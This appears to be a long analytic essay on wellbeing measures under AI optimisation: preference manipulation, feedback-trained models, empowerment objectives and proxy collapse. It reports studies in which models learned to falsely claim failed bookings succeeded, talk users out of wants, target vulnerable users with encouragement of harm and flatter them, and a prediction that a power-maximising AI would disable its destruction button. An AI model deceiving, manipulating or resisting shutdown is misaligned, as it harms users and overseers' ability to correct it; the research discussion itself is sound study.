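Prati and Senik recommend that surveys ask people how satisfied they are now, how satisfied they were a year ago and, at least once, how satisfied they were two weeks ago. Developers could collect the same three answers with each new batch of training data. A growing gap between how satisfied people said they were and how satisfied they later remember being would suggest that they might be using the scale differently, but wouldn't prove it.

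Even if people never change how they use the scale, a model that has to choose between policies may weigh their effects wrongly. Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reports experiments showing that the points on such scales are close to evenly spaced. Most published findings about whether something raises or lowers wellbeing hold up under the small departures from even spacing that the experiments allow, but estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment can change tenfold. A model trained on these answers might correctly predict that both money and jobs are good for people, yet be badly wrong about how much of one makes up for losing the other.

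A system rewarded for high answers can earn that reward by lowering people's standards just as well as by improving their lives. In Prati and Senik's formula, someone with a happiness of 6 answers 6 when *d* is 1. If the system persuaded them that the best possible life was a fifth less good than they had thought, *d* would drop to 0.8 and they would answer 7.5 without being any happier.

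## When an AI system can change what people want

An AI system that raises satisfaction scores by lowering people's standards has changed the people being surveyed. By contrast, if paid work disappeared, old measures might mislead, but researchers could still ask people how they were doing. If an AI system has shaped what people want, their answers partly measure the system's effects.

Suppose a customer wants to fly to New York. A booking assistant can find a flight or persuade the customer that New York isn't worth visiting. Either way, the customer ends up with no unmet desire. If persuasion is easier, training that rewards satisfied customers will favour persuasion. Elster's fox also stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't have when he decided they were sour, but nobody gained from his change of mind.

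### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a single *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The total score is

U = Σ *R*(*a*ₜ, θ)

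where *a*ₜ is the system's action at time *t* and θ is the state of mind used to judge it. Designers have to decide which θ to use, because the same person may judge the same action differently before and after it.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating them and scores seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old views. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0, and the system chooses between doing nothing and showing Bob conspiracy theories every day for five days.

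| Preferences that count | Score for showing them | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | Do nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | Show them |

The last two rules give different answers if the plan covers only one day. Showing Bob the material scores −100 by his preference at the time, so the system should do nothing, but +100 by his preference afterwards, so the system should show it to him.

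Carroll and colleagues find a problem with each rule. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time come close to using current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this rule, a system may accept a loss now to make the person easier to please later. The paper proves a general version for cases in which a person can switch permanently to a second set of preferences. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score after the switch than without it, causing the switch is the best policy over a long enough period. A large initial loss only delays this. If showing Bob conspiracy theories lost 10,000 points on the first day instead of 100, it would still give a higher total score from day 102.

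Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets attention immediately, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because it later loses trust.

Scoring a system by people's later preferences gives it even more freedom, because their earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, since people rate a response after it may have persuaded them.

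Earlier preferences seem safer to use as the standard, because the system can't alter them by changing the person. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, under this rule it should keep him one, and draw him back if he loses interest. Serving people's earlier preferences can also make them lose those preferences. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry wouldn't make him happy. An assistant following the rule would encourage him to become a poet, and he would then hate being one.

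The scores alone don't show which rule is right. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, and Bob with a child who hates practising but would come to love it. The scores could be the same, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. So a measure that records only how much people want things at each moment can't distinguish a good change from a bad one.

### What models learn from users' reactions

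Carroll and colleagues worked out which policies would score best, but training might never find them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would find such policies. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

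In one test, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in bad weather. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk users out of their trips, which left them with no unmet desire.

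In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Adding conventional safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of users rewarding encouragement.

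The experiment had no real users, and much of what the model learned was to lie or to encourage desires that users already had. It most clearly tried to change desires when travellers' bookings had failed and when users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned not to mention the drawbacks to undecided users, because those who went ahead with the harmful activity gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up with undecided users was unrealistic.

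A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that this weakened its main training signal.

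OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, optimizing over a longer period can also give a system more incentive to change people slowly.

Later research suggests that models treat susceptible users differently only when they can identify them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model to improve the emotion scores of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 500 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with the poster in 34% of cases. That rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for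 every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted this reassurance.

Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect of training, which raised the model's support for posters at fault by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no request. When users' goals were visible during training, the results mostly matched what Williams and colleagues had found. The model sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other users who were at fault.

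Human ratings don't always push models this way. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements about pairs of AI responses. People preferred the more agreeable response slightly more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection but −2.3 in another, so the result depends a lot on who rates the responses and what they are asked to judge.

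Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A desire theorist might recommend asking people again what they want, but their answers could supply this kind of information.

Experiments show that an agreeable AI model can change what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. A measure of how well people's intentions matched their desires would not have detected the harm, because the flattered participants also wanted to reconcile less.

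### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Even a prisoner with very few options can count as empowered under this definition, so it differs from the empowerment that AI researchers usually measure.

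Chat transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgements, the potential was moderate if a user regularly asked Claude to decide what was right, and severe if they systematically handed over their moral judgement. Another Claude model graded the conversations on a four-level scale. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

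The team, whose lead authors worked at Anthropic, also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The table combines these results with the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings when it happened |
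|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Below average |

The rated sample contained some apparent cases of distorted value judgements, so the table gives a rating for them. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential of at least one type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

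Users often asked for this kind of help. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, or had it write messages to a partner and sent them unchanged. Sharma and colleagues don't count all deference as disempowering, since an adult can reasonably choose to rely on someone else's judgement. Losing a skill needn't be disempowering either. Someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars can still go where they want.

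Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three types, and this held across subjects. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's actions or value judgements. The drop is weak evidence that people eventually notice the harm and mark it down, because the researchers identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings.

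Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and their ratings stayed above average. Approval was therefore least useful as a warning when Claude had changed someone's mind without their realising anything was wrong. The study would also tend to miss people who were pleased that their values had changed. Its figures probably understate how often disempowerment happens, but nobody knows by how much.

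Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts human judgements and supplies the reward in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 responses to each. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more responses to choose from. The model was therefore safer than raw approval would suggest, but it did little to correct the problem.

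### Which proxies a persuasive system can reach

Carroll and colleagues give another example on which theories of wellbeing disagree. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified to learn this at the start.

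If an AI assistant changes what Alice wants and she approves of the result, a measure of approval or satisfied desire records a success. The measure is correct under a simple desire theory, which counts whatever she now wants. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires can object if the assistant gave her false reassurance, but not if she knows the risks and has stopped caring about them. A theory that counts preferences about her whole life still needs a rule for choosing between her earlier and later preferences.

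AI systems can influence reported feelings too. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on an emotion score, and it sided with people who were in the wrong. But to a hedonist, if Alice really feels better, her wellbeing has risen, whatever the cause. The measure fails by hedonist standards if it misses later pain. Suppose losing her guilt raises Alice's mood by 1 point on each of 300 days, and illness then lowers it by 3 points on each of the next 200. The total is 300 − 600 = −300, but a company that stopped measuring after 300 days would record a gain. Measuring for longer would fix that error, but not one caused by a system that changed how people report their feelings.

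An objective-list theorist could use a blood test, which would show Alice's health getting worse however satisfied she was. If the theorist instead asked her to rate her own health, the assistant's reassurance might raise the score. Similarly, a record of how often people see their friends is harder to change through persuasion than their answers about whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want. But the record is a cruder measure, because people can meet often without being close. Some goods, such as the happiness and friendship on Fletcher's list, can't be separated from attitudes.

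A measure of Alice's capabilities might show no loss, because she is still free to buy and eat vegetables. To detect what the assistant did, the measure would have to include her ability to form and revise her own aims, which Nussbaum calls practical reason. Asking Alice whether she makes her own decisions wouldn't be enough, because she would probably say yes. Researchers could test whether she understands the risks, or whether she makes the same choices after a month without the assistant. These tests would give some evidence about her independence, but they couldn't establish which of her aims were really hers.

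Even a measure that doesn't rely on individuals' reports may depend on public opinion. Sen wants societies to choose and weigh capabilities through debate. If an AI system persuaded the public that health mattered less than it used to, officials might give health less weight or remove it from the list. Blood tests would still be accurate, but they would affect the score less or not at all.

### Telling education from manipulation

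Parents, teachers and therapists change what people want, and people are often grateful to them. If every change in preferences counted as harm, we would have to object to a school that taught children to enjoy reading. Carroll and colleagues accept that some influence is beneficial, and point out that it may be the main reason for building an AI tutor or therapist. A test for legitimate change therefore has to allow the kind of influence a piano teacher has and rule out the kind that draws people into conspiracy theories.

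Designers could judge a system's actions by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This prevents the system from changing the preferences it is judged by, but it also gives up on improving people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. Those preferences also get harder to estimate as AI spreads. If all of Alice's friends rely on AI assistants, nobody knows what she would want in a world without AI assistants.

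Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, *unambiguous desirability*. A system's behaviour passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Swimming lessons worth 5 points to someone's present self and 50 to their future self would pass. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because it is worth −100 to his present self. The piano lessons, which have the same numbers as the conspiracy theories, also fail, so the test would block some education that people later value.

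An action also fails the test if the person would object to it in even one of the states of mind the system could produce. A more persuasive system could produce more of these states, including very strange ones. If it could make Alice hate being healthy, her objection in that state could rule out help with her diet. The test might therefore permit less and less as AI systems became more capable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

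Another option is to ask people later whether they regret the change. *Position* (2026) argues that training on short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*, the paper proposes an optional mode that developers would judge by longer-term outcomes, including less regret and better self-understanding. Regret is useful evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret proves little, because the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs mostly didn't regret it. A system rewarded for low regret could also learn to make people comfortable with bad decisions.

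A test could instead look at how the change came about. Sharma and colleagues define influence as harmful if it makes beliefs less accurate or replaces a person's own values. Outsiders can often check the accuracy of beliefs, for example by finding out whether the booking succeeded or whether an assistant mentioned the dangers of smoking. It is much harder to check whether a person's own values were replaced, because everyone's values come partly from other people, and a value can be authentic even if others influenced it.

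It may help to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. An adult who signs up for piano lessons can agree to becoming more interested in music. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to ignore her future requests for unhealthy food. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent preferences about preferences, and suggest adding them. But advance consent covers only the changes people can foresee, and it would bind Alice to her earlier view even if she later had a good reason to change it.

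The incentives also differ. A music teacher may hope that pupils come to love the piano, but a school doesn't usually earn more by making its pupils easier to please. Designers could copy this arrangement by keeping users' reactions out of the reward, without having to settle which values are authentic. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. However, a paid rater knows less than Alice does about what is good for her, and an AI assistant may have changed the rater's preferences too.

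## Tests of AI assistants that widen people's options

Designers could also train an assistant to increase what a person can do, without rewarding it for anyone's approval, whether the user's or a paid rater's. Researchers have built small versions of such an assistant, mostly using *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later.

### Measuring influence in bits

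Suppose Ana stands in a corridor with two doors, one to a kitchen and one to a garden, and is equally likely to use either. An observer who learns which door she chose can tell whether she will be in the kitchen or the garden a minute later. That is one *bit* of information. If both doors led to the garden, the observer would learn nothing about her later location from her choice, and her empowerment would be zero bits.

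The general quantity is the *mutual information* between a person's action *a* and a later state of the world *s*:

I = average of log₂( P(*s* | *a*) / P(*s*) )

When both doors work, Ana is certain to reach the garden if she picks the garden door. Before anyone knows her choice, the probability that she will reach it is 50%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and log₂ 2 is 1 bit.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as the highest value that any pattern of choices could produce. Ana would therefore have 1 bit even if she never went into the garden, and in this respect empowerment resembles a capability.

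Many later studies use *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually does. If Ana picks the kitchen 90% of the time, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, and if she always picks it, it is zero. This measure does not capture Sen's distinction between a fasting Gandhi and a famine victim, because both would score zero if neither ever ate.

Even the original version differs from a capability, because it includes every effect a person can have, whether or not anyone has reason to value it. When actions have predictable results, this measure is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes, so it has the same faults as counting options. It also doesn't measure whether people get what they intended. If someone swapped the signs on Ana's doors, she would end up in the garden whenever she wanted the kitchen, and her empowerment would still be 1 bit.

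### An assistant that does not guess what people want

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase effective empowerment. The assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the human's latest action. It gets a higher reward when knowing the action makes a later state much easier to predict, because this indicates that the action mattered. By trial and error, it learns to help the human's choices make a difference, now and later, without estimating the human's goal.

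In the first test, a simulated human had to reach a target square on a grid while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than an earlier empowerment method but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than the earlier one, which did worse than moving blocks at random.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players prepared the dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The table shows the average rewards.

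| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the human's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison because the simulated cook could do a good deal alone. The new method beat it by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. An assistant that inferred the human's reward did about as well as the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline. In one game, the empowerment assistant followed the human's lead, as its designers had hoped. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

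Myers and colleagues ran no tests with real people, and they describe a case in which the objective would go wrong. Having a child greatly reduces a family's holiday options, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

### Goals spread evenly over every possible state

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. If people follow the Boltzmann model of choice described earlier,

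average reward ≥ (*e* / β) × √(effective empowerment)

where *e* is about 2.72 and β is the model's measure of how reliably people choose. Quadrupling empowerment therefore doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees. The guarantee requires a long enough time horizon and a world in which every state remains reachable. It is also an average over possible goals, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world.

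People are not equally likely to have every possible goal. Suppose an assistant in a building with 100 locked rooms can unlock either the kitchen and one bedroom or the other 98 rooms, which are empty storerooms. Unlocking two rooms gives a person a choice worth 1 bit, and unlocking 98 gives one worth up to 6.6 bits. If people were equally likely to want any of the rooms, unlocking the storerooms would be the right decision, since it would satisfy 98 goals out of 100. But nearly everyone wants to eat and sleep. Myers and colleagues note that for other distributions of goals, the argument needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. Calculating that correction requires knowing what people tend to want, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

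Effective empowerment partly avoids this problem, because unlocking storerooms that people never try adds nothing to the score. However, because the score is based on people's behaviour, it also reflects habits they formed when they had few options. If someone gave up on the kitchen years ago because it was always locked, an assistant that unlocks it doesn't raise their score unless they try the door again. This resembles the problem of adaptive preferences. An assistant could also raise the score by making people less decided. If it persuaded Ana to toss a coin instead of choosing the kitchen nine times out of ten, her effective empowerment would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

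The original version of empowerment avoids that fault but still counts useless options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising it can prefer giving people useless switches to giving them access to every goal they might have. In the paper's example, a person has three moves and one of four possible goals. The assistant can let the person operate a board of seven switches that do nothing for any goal. On each move the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the assistant instead disables the board and makes all four goals reachable, the person can reach one of them on one of the three moves, or reach none, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the switches,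 although the person can't achieve any goal with them.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has something to decide.

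The researchers had a language model estimate the probability of each stretch of existing code, then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the next three lines have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the running product is 0.9, then 0.72, then 0.036. With a threshold of 1 in 16, which they used with real people, the assistant would learn to write the first two lines and leave the third to the programmer.

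Eighteen programmers each tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, so some people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. But in simulated tests, it led to more correct programs than untrained assistants with short suggestions, which suggests that fewer interruptions were not its only advantage.

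The study shows that people can like an assistant built on this principle, but not that it widens their options. It also shows how easily the method comes to depend on present conditions. The assistant relied on a language model's predictions of what usually comes next, and it was trained on code written by another AI model as a substitute for human work. If programmers began to work in a new way, the language model might be uncertain what came next, so the assistant would suggest little, or it might confidently complete the old pattern.

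### From influence to achievable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace influence with the ability to achieve goals, citing Sen's capability approach as their inspiration. They define a goal as any set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, reduced a little for delay. The AI estimates this from a model of how the world works and how people behave, without trying to find out which goals people actually have.

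A person's *individual power* combines these capabilities:

power = log₂( Σ *C(g)*² )

where *C(g)* is the person's capability for goal *g* and the sum covers every goal on a list. If Ana can be sure of reaching either of two goals, her power is log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose she has two buttons, and each produces one of two outcomes at random. She can now reach any of four goals, but only at even odds. Her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring makes two reliable options better than four unreliable ones.

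The formula can also reflect conflicts between options if the list of goals includes combinations. The single parent who can have a job or look after her children, but not both, can reach two of the three goals, which gives her a power of 1 bit. A parent who could do both could reach all three and would have a power of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use a total that gives extra weight to those with the least power:

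total = −log₂( Σ 2^(−ξ × power) )

where the sum covers everyone affected, and a higher ξ protects the least powerful more. With ξ at 1, two people get these totals:

| Power of each person | Sum inside the logarithm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |
| 100 bits and 0 bits | just over 1 | just below 0 |

Simple addition would give the first two rows the same total. Under the formula used here, no gain for the more powerful person could make up for the other person having no choice.

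That protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, which gives a total of −0.58. If an AI removed one person's last choice and raised the other two to 3 bits, the total would improve to −0.32. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit is safe from any gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Designers would have to set ξ to about 20 to protect one person against gains to a million others.

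### Proofs and stylised cases

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of these formulas from axioms. One axiom is that adding an unreachable goal must not change someone's power. Others are that reliable options must be better than unreliable ones, and that someone's power over two unrelated situations must equal the sum of their power over each. They prove that these and a few other axioms require the logarithm of a sum of capabilities, each raised to an exponent greater than 1. The proofs don't establish that people should accept the axioms, or that an AI following the formulas would be good for anyone.

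The axioms also leave some choices open. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest formula for capability that fits the axioms and choose an exponent of 2 by appealing to symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits. With an exponent of 2, someone who has no control over which of *k* equally likely outcomes occurs has −log₂ *k* bits. This symmetry gives little reason to think that 2 is the right exponent for measuring how well off people are.

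The predictions about behaviour come from deliberately simple cases. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who chooses imperfectly. With an exponent of 2, the best number is about e^β − 1, or about six options if β is 2. An AI maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. In another case, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI does best by asking for confirmation once. With a small allowance for delay, this raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96.

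Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI that thinks it is useful to people will usually let them pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. It may disable the pause button too if it thinks people would pause it often or would lose a lot of power without its help. They also expect the AI to follow social norms, share resources fairly, and sometimes mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them achieve more goals. They offer these predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis.

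The experimental evidence is slight. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an AI shared a small grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The list of goals included every open square, so opening the door was bound to score well.

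### What happens to bystanders

Most of these tests involve one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

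| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives had similar effects when the assistant was weak but very different effects when it was strong. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere.

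Maximising the user's empowerment still left the bystander worse off in at least a quarter of the layouts in every condition. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. But "worse off" was measured against an assistant acting at random, so some of these cases were failures to help. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, while the trained one left it there because the user didn't need that corner.

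Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. An inequality-averse total like Heitzig and Potham's might protect bystanders better than a simple sum, but the assistant would still have to help the user less when the two compete for the same space.

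### Whether these measures would hold up in new conditions

The best argument for these measures is that their basic formulas contain no data about what people value now, so changes in values can't make them outdated. If paid work disappeared, Heitzig and Potham's measure would rise if people could achieve more goals than before, and fall if they could achieve fewer. It is also harder for an assistant to raise this measure by changing what people want. The booking assistant that talked customers out of visiting New York wouldn't improve its score by doing so, because reaching New York would stay on the list of goals whether or not the customer still wanted to go.

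For the same reason, the measures don't distinguish valuable options from trivial ones, which is a failure by capability theorists' own standard. Suppose one goal on the list is having a close friend, the other 1,000 are each owning a car in a different shade, and Ana can be sure of achieving any of them. Her power is log₂ 1,001. If she could no longer have a close friend, it would fall to log₂ 1,000, a loss of about 0.001 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the score. They suggest treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world.

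Heitzig and Potham's AI also relies on knowledge of present conditions to model human behaviour. It has to predict how someone would pursue each goal, including which social norms they would follow and how often they would make mistakes. If better advice made people more reliable and raised β from 2 to 4, the best menu in the simple case above would grow from about six options to about 54, but an AI using the old model would keep offering about six.

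An AI model that overestimates what people can achieve would be worse than an outdated one. If Ana could reach each of two goals only half the time, her true power would be log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit, but an AI that believed she would always succeed would score it as 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking". The score might also miss the distorted beliefs and borrowed values that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude, because someone can be very good at achieving goals that are not really their own.

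These studies contain almost no direct evidence about radical change. Myers and colleagues trained and tested their assistant in the same kind of environment, and so did Yang and colleagues. Ellis and colleagues came closest to testing a shift. Their assistant learned from code written by one AI model, then helped real people and a different AI model playing the programmer. The change was modest, and every problem was still a familiar type of programming puzzle.

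Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI starts out not knowing people's goals, gradually learns them, and gives more weight to the more likely ones. The planner in Kreps's model treats future tastes in much the same way. The AI could then learn that friendship matters more to Ana than the colour of her car. But it could also raise its score by persuading her to want things that are easier to achieve, and its weights would go out of date if her goals changed faster than it learned.

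## When adding measures prevents proxy collapse

An AI system could learn that Ana values friendship far more than the colour of her car and still miss something else she cares about. Its score would then give it no reason to protect that thing. Adding measures is the obvious remedy, and researchers have worked out some conditions under which it prevents proxy collapse, where raising a score stops raising wellbeing or starts to lower it.

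A government that tracks only health could add a measure of friendship to cover a good it had left out, or a second measure of health to catch mistakes in the first. Which of these purposes an added measure serves depends on the theory of wellbeing. To a hedonist, a friendship survey is one more imperfect guide to pleasure, while to an objective-list theorist it measures a separate part of wellbeing.

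### What happens to goods that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods and an AI system whose score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one good means less of another. Each good has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. More of any good makes the person better off if nothing else changes, and more of any measured good raises the score.

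They prove that if the system raises the score as far as possible and the world settles into a final state, every good the score omits ends at its floor. To see why, suppose that friendship has no measure and is still above its floor in the final state. The system could reduce friendship a little and spend the freed resources on a measured good, such as income. The score would rise, so the state wasn't final. The argument works however small the rise is.

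This doesn't yet show that people end up worse off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the levels of these four goods. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Because the levels are squared, each extra unit of a good uses up more of the 100 than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses up 3, while going from 7 to 8 uses up 15.

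Suppose no good can fall below zero and the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or good engagement but plenty of diversity and community wellbeing. Community wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and good engagement. The system raises those two equally and takes the resources equally from the other two.

| Stage | Levels | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
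| Start | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anyone who watched only the score would see steady improvement, but between the last two rows, utility falls by about 1.86 while the score rises by about 0.14.

If the designers measure more goods and count them equally, the system divides everything among those goods. Utility starts at 16 and ends at 10 with one good measured, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Measuring only one or two goods therefore lowers utility, but an incomplete list of three raises it, even though the fourth good ends at zero.

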